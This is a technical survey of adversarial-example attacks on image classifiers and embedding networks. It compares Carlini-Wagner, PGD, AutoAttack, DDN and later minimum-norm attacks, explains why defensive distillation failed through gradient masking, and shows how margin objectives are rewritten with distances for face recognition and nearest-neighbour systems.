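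PGD takes little compute, but it tests only one perturbation budget at a time, and its result depends on its settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify three weaknesses: the step size is fixed, the loss usually stops improving after a few iterations regardless of how many are run, and the algorithm does not adapt to its progress.

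### The comparison of 2016

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For both gradient-sign methods, they searched for the smallest ε that produced the target class and counted the attack as a success however large that ε was. The table gives the success rate and the mean l-infinity distance of the successful attacks.

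| Images and target | Carlini-Wagner | Iterative gradient sign | FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, random | 0.16 (100%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.26 (42%) |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.013 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.029 (51%) |
| ImageNet, random | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| MNIST, hardest | 0.23 (100%) | 0.26 (100%) | none (0%) |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.019 (100%) | 0.023 (100%) | 0.34 (1%) |
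| ImageNet, hardest | 0.01 (100%) | 0.03 (98%) | none (0%) |

The search covered every ε, so each FGSM failure means that no step length in the chosen direction reached the target class. Taking many steps removed nearly all of these failures. Most of the advantage over FGSM under the l-infinity norm therefore comes from taking more than one step, and the Carlini-Wagner attack adds a smaller improvement.

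The paper states that the new attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier ones in every case, but its results include an exception. For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign reached a mean distance of 0.0078, against 0.0092 for Carlini-Wagner. In the untargeted test on ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner and both gradient-sign methods needed the same distance, 0.004, which is about one of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness.

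The gap was wider under the other norms. DeepFool, an untargeted l2 attack, treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest decision boundary and repeats until the label changes. Its mean distance was 2.11 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, against 1.36 and 0.17 for Carlini-Wagner. Under the l0 norm, the main competitor was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which picks the pixels that most help the target class and changes them a pair at a time. With a random target on MNIST, the better of its two versions changed 45 pixels on average, compared with 16 for Carlini-Wagner. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because each step would have had to consider about 2³⁶ pairs.

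Carlini and Wagner's l2 and l-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. They gave no exact times because some of the programs processed many images in parallel and others did not. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for an attacker but too slow for adversarial training, which runs the attack repeatedly as the network learns.

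### How defensive distillation failed

Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, seemed to solve the problem of adversarial examples. It reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5% and needed only one extra round of training.

The method uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before computing probabilities. A higher temperature gives more even probabilities. Training has four steps:

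1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again at T = 100.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

Defensive distillation trains a network on probabilities instead of hard labels, which its designers hoped would prevent overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples might lie. Instead, it made the network's logits larger. During training, the softmax divides the logits by a temperature T of 100, so the network has to learn logits about 100 times larger to give confident answers. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. When T is set to 1 after training, the softmax no longer shrinks these logits.

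Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds another class's by 8 in an ordinary network and by 800 in a distilled one. The other class gets a probability of about 0.0003 in the first network and about 10⁻³⁴⁷ in the second. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the second probability is stored as zero. Its gradient is also zero, which gives an attack that relies on it no direction to move in. In exact arithmetic, taking the logarithm would cancel the tiny factor in the gradient, but it can't recover a probability that has already been rounded to zero.

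The version of JSMA that uses logits instead of probabilities fails for another reason. It weights changes in all logits equally, even for classes that have no chance of being predicted. If changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but raises the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA doesn't change that pixel. Larger logits make these irrelevant differences larger too.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first broke the defence by repairing JSMA. They divided the logits by T before the softmax to restore the gradients, and chose single pixels instead of pairs. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the comparison favours the ordinary one.

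The attacks in their longer paper needed no repair. They use logits, and larger logits only lower the constant c that the attack needs. In the one-pixel example from the previous section, multiplying the logits by 100 lowers the smallest successful c from 0.5 to 0.005 and leaves the perturbation at 0.5. All three attacks succeeded on every image, at these mean distances for a random target:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
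| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| l2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| l-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that distillation added almost no value is a little too harsh for CIFAR-10, where the l2 distance rose by 82% and the l-infinity distance by 77%, to 0.023. But 0.023 is only about six brightness steps out of 255. The distances are also upper bounds on the smallest successful perturbation, and two separately trained networks can differ for reasons unrelated to distillation.

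Varying the temperature gave clearer evidence. Papernot and colleagues had found that attack success on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, so the defence seemed to grow stronger with T. Carlini and Wagner saw the same fall when they ran JSMA. With their own l2 attack, however, the correlation between temperature and mean distance was −0.05, so raising the temperature had made the older attack fail without moving the adversarial examples any farther from the original inputs.

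They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients, by making adversarial examples for an ordinary network and trying them on the distilled one. Distillation made this kind of transfer harder but did not prevent it. Between two ordinary networks, a confidence parameter κ of about 20 was enough for nearly all examples to transfer, whereas the distilled network required κ = 40 for 100% success.

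Carlini and Wagner recommend the transfer test for every proposed defence, but a failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness. In *TransferBench*, Brau (2025) tested newer transfer attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some with robust target networks, and found that the attacks did not generalise to the harder settings.

### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby. The cause here is rounding, but masking can also come from a step in the model that has no useful gradient or behaves randomly. Masking makes a network's robustness harder to test without necessarily improving it.

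Croce and Hein showed the effect on another CIFAR-10 classifier. They ran 100 iterations of PGD with the cross-entropy loss and an l-infinity budget of 0.031. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. When they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, the gradients were no longer mostly zero and the measured robust accuracy fell sharply.

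Carlini and Wagner report that FGSM still failed on distilled networks after they divided the logits, and that they could not explain why. A tester who fixes one cause of masking therefore cannot assume there are no others.

The logit margin is less prone to the problem than cross-entropy, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

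DLR = −(logit of the correct class − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If the correct class has a logit of 8 and the next two have 5 and 2, the DLR is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 raises the margin from 3 to 300 and leaves the DLR at −0.5.

### Two meanings of "CW"

Papers use the label "CW" both for the Carlini-Wagner attack and for PGD that takes only its margin loss from that attack. Croce and Hein, for example, define a "CW loss" as the largest incorrect-class logit minus the correct-class logit and maximise it with PGD.

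| | Carlini-Wagner attack | PGD with the CW loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | distance plus c times the margin | the margin alone |
| Budget | none | fixed at ε |
| Constant c | searched for each image | none |
| Result for each image | smallest distance found | success or failure at ε |

A "CW" result reported as a single accuracy at a fixed ε, such as 8/255, usually comes from PGD, while one reported as mean or median distances with a search over c comes from the original attack.

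PGD is stronger with the CW loss than with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein tested both losses on 43 classifiers trained for l-infinity robustness. With the PGD settings that most often gave the lowest accuracy, the average robust accuracy was 54.84% for cross-entropy and 50.42% for the CW loss. But PGD searches within a fixed ε and doesn't look for the network's smallest adversarial perturbation.

### AutoAttack

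Croce and Hein wanted a test that needed no tuning for each new defence, and they started by improving PGD. Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), begins with a large step size of 2ε. At set points, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. Of the 43 classifiers, APGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD versions on 32 with cross-entropy, 37 with the CW loss and 35 with DLR.

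AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- APGD with cross-entropy.
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, run against nine target classes.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that approximates the decision boundary as flat and moves along it towards the original image, also run against nine classes.
- Square Attack, which uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so that gradient masking cannot stop it.

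Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence. It does not include the Carlini-Wagner attack, and its standard output is accuracy at a chosen perturbation limit ε, so it does not replace measuring how large a perturbation is needed to fool a model.

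### Later minimum-norm attacks

The slowest part of the Carlini-Wagner attack is the search for c. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (the DDN paper) reports that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ between MNIST images, and was often higher for networks with adversarial training.

DDN avoids the need for c by controlling the perturbation's length directly. At each step it moves the perturbation along the normalised gradient of the cross-entropy, then rescales it to a chosen length. It shortens that length by 5% if the current image is adversarial and extends it by 5% if not. In the one-pixel example, where any change of 0.5 or more succeeds, a starting length of 1 falls to 0.513 after 13 reductions. The next reduction gives 0.488, which fails, and the length then alternates between the two sides of the boundary. Each pair of steps,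 one failure and one success, shortens it by 0.25%, so the attack reaches 0.501 after about 33 steps in total, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack would have needed several complete runs.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN with 300 steps took 30 minutes and found perturbations with a mean l2 distance of 0.375, compared with more than 35 hours and a mean of 0.469 for the full Carlini-Wagner attack. On an undefended MNIST network, however, Carlini-Wagner found slightly smaller perturbations, with a mean of 1.396 against 1.424 for DDN with 1,000 steps.

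On an MNIST network with adversarial training, however, DDN was a stronger attack than Carlini-Wagner. At an l2 budget of 1.5, the network's accuracy was 73.0% under Carlini-Wagner and 69.9% under DDN. When Rony and colleagues used the smallest perturbation that Carlini-Wagner, DDN or DeepFool found for each image, accuracy fell to 67.3%. Carlini-Wagner alone had overstated the network's accuracy at this budget by at least 5.7 points.

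The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends the idea to the l0, l1 (sum of absolute changes) and l-infinity norms. It uses the logit margin instead of cross-entropy. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary from the margin and the gradient. It also allows perturbations shorter than the current limit instead of always scaling them up to it. *HO-FMN* (2024) adds an automatic search for the attack's settings.

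*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* compares median l2 distances after 1,000 queries per run, with settings tuned for each image. On an undefended MNIST network, Carlini-Wagner reached 1.49 and FMN reached 1.41. On an adversarially trained network, Carlini-Wagner reached 4.22 and FMN reached 1.23, so Carlini-Wagner made the network look more than three times as robust. The short run explains part of this gap. Rony and colleagues gave Carlini-Wagner up to 90,000 steps on what appears to be the same network and found a median of 2.11, still well above FMN's 1.23.

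### Where the attack ranks now

*AttackBench*, whose conference version came out in April 2025, compares attacks under equal conditions. Each attack gets a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps. The benchmark records the best perturbation found within that limit, even if the attack would have returned a worse one.

Its score, called optimality, compares an attack's accuracy curve with the curve that results from taking the smallest perturbation any attack found for each image:

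optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero. A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the combined curve up to ε₀. Suppose a network classifies four images correctly and the smallest known distances are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. Then ε₀ is 1.0, and A* is the mean of those distances, 0.55. An attack that finds distances of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 has an area of 0.65 and a score of 0.35/0.45, or 78%.

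The table shows the l2 scores, in per cent, for DDN and five implementations of Carlini-Wagner (CW) on the benchmark's five CIFAR-10 networks. The last column is the mean over the five networks.

| Attack and library | Undefended | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | Gradient obfuscation | Adversarial training with augmented data | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
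| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| CW, AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| CW, Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| CW, CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| CW, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| CW, Torchattacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |

On the undefended network, the best Carlini-Wagner implementations come within about two points of DDN. The gap is much wider on some of the defended networks, where an accurate measurement matters most. The choice of library matters more than the choice between these two attacks: AdvLib's Carlini-Wagner is 11 points behind DDN on average, and Torchattacks' version is another 17 points behind AdvLib's. Torchattacks' version used at most 553 forward passes on any of the five networks, leaving much of its allowance unused.

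Under the l-infinity norm, Carlini-Wagner was among the five lowest-scoring attacks on CIFAR-10. It scored 62.5%, slightly below FGSM's 62.9%, though the benchmark ran FGSM at several perturbation budgets to find the smallest one that worked. The leading attack, a targeted form of APGD, scored 97.6%. AdvLib's l-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner fooled one network on every image but scored only 0.6% on it, because its perturbations were far larger than necessary.

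These rankings put the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage because the benchmark had to shorten the attack's search for c to fit the limit. The default settings of Carlini's own program allow 90 times as many steps, and a long, well-tuned run can do better than these scores suggest. But few testers have a reason to do such a run when DDN reaches similar or smaller distances in minutes.

In July 2025, *Evaluating the Evaluators* named four attacks that consistently outperformed the rest: DDN, APGD, PDPGD and σ-zero, which is designed for the l0 norm. None of them matched the combined curve on every network. An attack with a high average score can also fail completely on a particular network. FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, scored about 97% under the l2 norm on the undefended network but about 1% on the one with gradient obfuscation. The *AttackBench* paper therefore advises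 testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones. All of its results are for image classifiers, so the ranking may not apply to embedding networks.

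## How is the attack rewritten for distances between embeddings?

The Carlini-Wagner attack compares logits, which an embedding network doesn't have. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a library for testing face-recognition networks, therefore uses an objective based on distance instead. The rest of the attack can stay the same, including the search for c, the change of variables and the Adam optimiser.

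### Putting distances in place of logits

An embedding system assigns an input to the nearest class, so the negative distance can replace the logit, as in the prototypical networks of Snell and colleagues.

Let f be the embedding network and Dₖ(x′) the distance from f(x′) to class k. For a classifier, the targeted margin objective is

max(largest other logit − logit of t, −κ)

With −Dₖ in place of each logit, the largest other logit becomes minus the smallest other distance. The targeted form is then

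Mₜ(x′) = max(Dₜ(x′) − min Dₖ(x′), −κ)

where the minimum runs over all classes k other than t. If an image lies 0.4 from its own class, 0.7 from a third class and 1.0 from the target, the margin is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. It reaches zero when the target ties with the nearest other class. The l2 attack minimises ‖δ‖² + c · Mₜ(x + δ), as before.

The untargeted form starts from the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. For a correct class s, the same substitution gives

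M(x′) = max(min Dₖ(x′) − Dₛ(x′), −κ)

with the minimum over all classes other than s.

To lower these functions, the attack needs the gradient of a distance with respect to the pixels. For the distance D between an input x and an anchor a, Panum and colleagues give it as

∇D = (1/D) · (f(x) − f(a))ᵀ · J

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. A step against the gradient of the targeted margin pulls the embedding towards the target and pushes it away from whichever other class is nearest at that moment. The remaining classes have no influence on the step.

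With κ = 0, the attack counts a tie as a success. Panum and colleagues break ties between anchors at random, so a tied example would fool their system only some of the time. A very small positive κ avoids this.

The distances can be squared or not, since squaring doesn't change which class is nearest. Squaring does make the margin simpler. For one anchor per class, with embeddings aₜ and aₛ,

‖f(x) − aₜ‖² − ‖f(x) − aₛ‖² = 2 f(x) · (aₛ − aₜ) + ‖aₜ‖² − ‖aₛ‖²

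The right-hand side is linear in f(x), so its slope is the same wherever the embedding lies. The logit margin has a similar advantage over probabilities.

### The shortest route to a wrong answer

Suppose an input is embedded at (0, 0), its own class has an anchor at (1, 0), and another class has an anchor at (0, 3). Suppose also that the embedding equals the input, so moving the embedding by one unit takes a perturbation of size one.

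The points equally far from both anchors form the line 3y − x = 4, and the shortest route to the line is perpendicular to it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, derive a formula for its length:

(Dₜ² − Dₛ²) / (2 · distance between the anchors) = (9 − 1) / (2√10) = 4/√10 ≈ 1.26

The route ends at (−0.4, 1.2), which is 1.84 from both anchors.

The margin objective finds this point. With squared distances, the attack solves

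minimise x² + y² + c · max(0, 8 + 2x − 6y)

If c is below 0.4, the minimum is at (−c, 3c), which is short of the line. If c is 0.4 or more, the minimum is at (−0.4, 1.2). The earlier formula 2m/g² also gives a required c of 0.4, since the margin starts at m = 8 and has a slope of g = √40.

### Pushing away and matching

Some attacks have the simpler aim of pushing the embedding away from its own class. *Face-Off* (Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that alters photographs to stop face-recognition services from identifying the people in them. The untargeted version maximises the mean distance, within a fixed budget, between the embedding of the altered photograph and those of other photographs of the same person.

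In the plane, pushing the embedding straight away from its own anchor moves it to the left. The nearest anchor changes only at (−4, 0), which is 5 units from both anchors. A tester who raised the budget until this attack succeeded would report a distance of 4 instead of 1.26, overstating the robustness about threefold.

The error can be much larger. If the other anchor were at (3, 0), directly behind the embedding's own anchor, moving the embedding left would never make the other anchor the nearest, but moving it 2 units right would.

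The error also depends on how the network stretches the input space. Suppose the anchors are again at (1, 0) and (0, 3), but the network multiplies vertical movements by 10. The shortest successful perturbation falls to 0.13, while pushing away still takes a perturbation of length 4, 30 times as long. If the network multiplies horizontal movements by 10 instead, the two lengths are 0.38 and 0.40.

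Another simple aim is to copy the embedding of a chosen target image. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced this approach, often called feature matching, before the Carlini-Wagner attack existed. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) writes the problem as

minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(x_g)‖², subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε

where x_g is the image to imitate and φ is the output of a chosen layer of the network. The attacker needs a target image and a layer but no target label, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. The same review reports that when Sabour and colleagues converted the altered internal representations back into pictures, the pictures resembled the target image.

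Feature matching moves an embedding farther than is needed to get a wrong label. In the plane, a perfect match requires moving 3 units to (0, 3), but moving only 1.33 units in that direction reaches the point where the distances tie.

| Aim | End point | Length | Compared with the shortest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance margin | (−0.4, 1.2) | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| Towards the other anchor, stopping at the tie | (0, 1.33) | 1.33 | 1.05 |
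| Exact match with the other anchor | (0, 3) | 3.00 | 2.37 |
| Straight away from the own anchor | (−4, 0) | 4.00 | 3.16 |

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, describe an attack that moves the input in a straight line towards each stored sample of a wrong class and keeps the shortest successful move. They state that this attack is optimal when the system uses only the nearest neighbour. The second row of the table is a counterexample, because the shortest route there runs at right angles to the boundary, not towards the other anchor.

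They also tested feature matching on MNIST digits, against a network that classifies by nearest neighbours in several of its layers. At an l-infinity budget of 0.2, matching the first layer's output to that of an image from another class left accuracy at 88.9%, while their attack, which targets the neighbours' votes, reduced it to 17.4%. Their attack used every layer and feature matching used only the first, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the different aims.

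### The untargeted margin can follow the wrong class

The untargeted margin always uses the currently nearest wrong class, which may not be the easiest to reach. For example, if we add a third class to the plane with an anchor at (2.8, 0), it is slightly closer to the input than the anchor at (0, 3), so gradient descent moves the embedding to the right. The third class remains the nearest wrong class throughout, and the label changes only at (1.9, 0). The attack returns a distance of 1.9, although a targeted attack on the class at (0, 3) would return 1.26.

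Running the targeted attack on every wrong class, as Carlini and Wagner prefer for classifiers, avoids this error, but an embedding system may store thousands of classes. Running it only on the classes that look easiest to reach is a compromise that takes less computation. Wang and colleagues' formula could give a first ranking of the classes, though it measures distance in the embedding space and doesn't account for how the network stretches the input space.

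### Thresholds for verification

In verification there is no second class to compare with, so the acceptance threshold, written θ here, takes its place. Yang and colleagues call an attack that causes a false reject dodging and one that causes a false accept impersonation. If D is the distance to the reference photograph, the margin objectives are

dodging: max(θ − D(x′), −κ)

impersonation: max(D(x′) − θ, −κ)

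Yang and colleagues print the dodging form with κ = 0 and describe the change to impersonation as straightforward.

Their FaceNet model has a threshold of 1.159 on the squared distance. If two photographs of one person have a squared distance of 0.5, a dodging attack has to raise it by 0.659. If photographs of two strangers have a squared distance of 1.8, an impersonation attack has to lower it by 0.641. The thresholds of the 15 networks they tested range from 1.083 to 1.683, so a squared distance of 1.4 counts as a match on only some of them. The attack therefore has to use the threshold of the network under test.

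When the distance exactly equals the threshold θ, dodging succeeds only if the system rejects the pair, and impersonation succeeds only if the system accepts it. A small positive κ again removes the ambiguity.

Increasing the distance to the reference photograph is a sound aim for dodging, because no other distance matters. Reducing the distance to the target's photograph is likewise sound for impersonation. The threshold is still useful in a minimum-norm attack because it stops the attack from enlarging the perturbation after a pair has crossed the threshold.

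Some systems store many people and also reject strangers. They find the nearest anchor and accept the match only if its distance is within the threshold. To impersonate person t, the attack has to satisfy both conditions, so the margin objective takes the larger of the two shortfalls:

max(Dₜ(x′) − min Dₖ(x′), Dₜ(x′) − θ, −κ)

### What counts as the distance to a class

When a class has several anchors, the distance to the class can mean at least four things:

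- the distance to one chosen anchor
- the distance to the centroid
- the mean of the distances to all the anchors
- the distance to the nearest anchor.

These can give different labels for the same input. For example, suppose an input's embedding is at 0 on a line, class A has anchors at −1 and 5, and class B has one anchor at 2.5.

| Distance used | To class A | To class B | Closer class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
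| One chosen anchor, here the one at 5 | 5 | 2.5 | B |
| Centroid | 2 | 2.5 | A |
| Mean distance | 3 | 2.5 | B |
| Nearest anchor | 1 | 2.5 | A |

If the system uses the centroid rule, it assigns the input to class A. By mean distance, however, B is already closer, so an untargeted attack that used mean distances would count the unaltered input as a success. The objective should therefore use the same distance as the system's decision rule. If it uses a different distance, the attack should at least check each candidate with that rule before recording it.

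Using a single anchor can also make the attack stop too early. In the plane, suppose that the input's own class has a second anchor at (−1, 1). An attack that used only the anchor at (1, 0) would still stop at (−0.4, 1.2), but that point is only 0.63 from the second anchor, so its label is still correct. The nearest point that works is now (0.5, 1.5), at a distance of 1.58 from the input instead of 1.26.

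Face-Off uses two of these distances. Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume that a face-recognition service chooses the nearest centroid, but their attack uses the mean distance to a person's photographs. In their tests, increasing the mean distance was a stronger attack than pushing the embedding away from the centroid.

With squared distances, the two would give the same gradient. The mean squared distance to a class's anchors equals the squared distance to the centroid plus the spread of the anchors around it:

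mean of ‖f(x) − aᵢ‖² = ‖f(x) − centroid‖² + mean of ‖aᵢ − centroid‖²

For class A above, this is 13 = 4 + 9. The last term doesn't depend on the input, so it shifts the point at which two classes tie but cannot change the direction of a step. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use ordinary distances, for which the gradients differ because each anchor pulls or pushes with equal strength, however far away it is.

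### The hinge printed in the Face-Off paper

For targeted attacks, Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the Carlini-Wagner attack a hinge, a function that is zero once the attack has met its condition:

G(x′, t) = max(0, Dₜ(x′) − max Dₖ(x′) + κ)

where the inner maximum runs over all classes other than t. The different position of κ is harmless, because max(0, a + κ) equals max(a, −κ) plus the constant κ. But the substitution of distances for logits gives a minimum where the paper prints a maximum. The maximum may be left over from the formula for logits.

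With the maximum, the target only has to be closer than the farthest other class. An earlier version of the paper, by Gao, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *Face-Off*, contains a third form, which compares the target only with the person's own class:

max(0, Dₜ(x′) − Dₛ(x′) + κ)

The next table shows the values of the three forms with κ = 0 for an original photograph and an altered one. For simplicity, the distances are the same in all three.

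| | Original | Altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to own class | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Distance to target | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Distance to a third person | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Distance to a fourth person | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Hinge with the minimum, as derived | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Hinge with the own class only | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hinge with the maximum, as printed | 0 | 0 |

The printed hinge is zero for the original photograph, even though the photograph is still nearest to the correct class. A program that treated zero as success would report that no perturbation was needed, making the network look weaker than it is. If the program checked the label instead, it would get no gradient from the hinge at the starting point, so it would stay there however large c became, and the network would look robust. A larger κ would make the hinge positive again, but a value of zero would still not guarantee the target label.

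The experiments seem to have used the form with the source person's own class. Gao and colleagues write that, for each photograph, the loss functions require a target label, a set of photographs of the source person and a set of the target person. A maximum over all other people would need everyone's photographs. According to the instructions in wi-pi's *Face-Off*, the researchers' code repository, users who want the hinge loss also need to prepare a set of their own faces. The published paper also describes κ as the desired separation from the source person's samples. This does not prove which formula the program computed, since the instructions do not give one.

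The form that compares the target with the photograph's own class suits a privacy tool. Once the altered photograph is closer to the target than to the real person, a nearest-class system gives a wrong name, though not necessarily the target's. In the altered photograph above, the hinge is zero but the system would name the third person.

### When several neighbours vote

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k stored samples closest to the input and takes a majority vote of their labels. For k = 1, the margin objective works if Dₖ is the distance to the nearest anchor of each class. For larger k, the attack has to change several votes, which have no useful gradient. Each stored sample is either among the k nearest or not, so a small movement of the input usually leaves the votes unchanged.

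In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the vote with a smooth function. A sample votes if its distance from the input is at most η, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. They approximated this sharp cut-off with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and solved

minimise Σ wᵢ · σ(‖xᵢ − (x + δ)‖ − η), with a limit on the size of δ

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αu)) and the steepness α is 4. The weight wᵢ is 1 for stored samples of the class that the attack wants and −1 for samples of the correct class. Minimising the sum draws samples of the wrong class inside the cut-off and pushes samples of the correct class outside it. For an embedding network, the distances are between embeddings instead of inputs.

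With η = 2, the sigmoid is 0.12 for a sample at distance 1.5 and 0.88 for one at distance 2.5. It flattens farther out, and at distance 5 its slope is about 40,000 times smaller than at the cut-off, so a distant sample barely affects the search. Probability-based objectives for classifiers have the same weakness.

A year later, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, replaced the sigmoid with a hinge:

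minimise Σ max(0, wᵢ · (‖xᵢ − (x + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ) + c · ‖δ‖²

The hinge is meant to avoid numerical overflow and underflow in the exponential, and it also keeps a strong gradient for distant samples of the wrong class. The constant Δ, for example 0.00001, prevents exact ties, much like a small κ. Here c multiplies the size of the perturbation, as in Szegedy and colleagues' formula.

The new attack also updates η and the chosen samples as the input moves. In the plane example with the two original anchors and k = 1, η starts at 1, the distance to the embedding's own anchor. If η stays at 1, the attack has to bring the embedding within 1 unit of the other anchor, which takes a move of 2 units to (0, 2). An attack that updates η can stop after 1.26 units at the true solution, (−0.4, 1.2), where the nearest anchor is 1.84 away.

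Sitawarin and Wagner made two other main changes. They took half of the chosen samples from the correct class, so that the attack also pushes those neighbours away. They also repeated the search from nearby samples of wrong classes, because a search that starts only at the original input can get stuck.

The attacks were compared on a classifier that stored 1,000 images each of the digits 3 and 5 and measured distances directly between pixels. For k = 1, an exact method by other researchers can find the smallest perturbation, so the attacks' results can be compared with the true minimum.

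| Attack | Mean l2 distance, k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | Approximate time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact method | 2.48 | not practical | not practical | 30 hours |
| Approximate version of the exact method | 2.48 | 2.99 | 3.25 | 2 to 44 hours |
| Sigmoid attack of 2019 | 3.43 | 3.91 | 3.98 | 1 minute |
| Hinge attack of 2020 | 2.75 | 2.97 | 3.09 | 5 minutes |

For k = 1, the sigmoid attack overstated the smallest distance by 39% and the hinge attack by 11%. For k = 3 and k = 5, the hinge attack found the smallest perturbations of any method compared, but without exact values, their gap from the true minimum is unknown.

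The exact method works on pixels because the condition "closer to this sample than to that one" is linear in the perturbation. Wang and colleagues use the same fact for metrics that apply a linear transformation to the input before measuring distance. With one neighbour, they solve a convex problem for each stored sample of a wrong class that they cannot rule out in advance, and keep the smallest perturbation. Sitawarin and Wagner explain that the method fails for deep embedding networks because a condition that is linear in the embedding is not linear in the pixels. For these networks, gradient-based attacks give only an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, even when their objective matches the decision rule exactly.

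## Why can the attack fail on an embedding network that is not robust?

The Carlini-Wagner attack is more likely to miss adversarial examples on an embedding network than on a classifier, because the result depends on reference images, stored anchors and rankings as well as on the network. Most of the resulting errors make the network seem more robust than it is.

### No gradient at the original image

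Some attacks only try to move an input's embedding as far as possible from where it started, which requires no anchors or labels. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests image retrieval this way, by maximising the squared distance between the embeddings of the original and the perturbed image. With J again for the matrix of derivatives, the gradient of that distance is

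∇‖f(x′) − f(x)‖² = 2 · (f(x′) − f(x))ᵀ · J

At x′ = x the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero for any network. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it returns the original image. PGD also stays at the original image if it starts there, however many steps it takes. Using the unsquared distance doesn't help, because its gradient has the distance in the denominator and becomes 0/0.

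The Carlini-Wagner attack gets stuck in the same way. Take a one-pixel network with f(x) = 3x, and suppose the attack succeeds once the squared distance reaches 0.36, which happens at δ = 0.2. The objective is

δ² + c · max(0, 0.36 − 9δ²)

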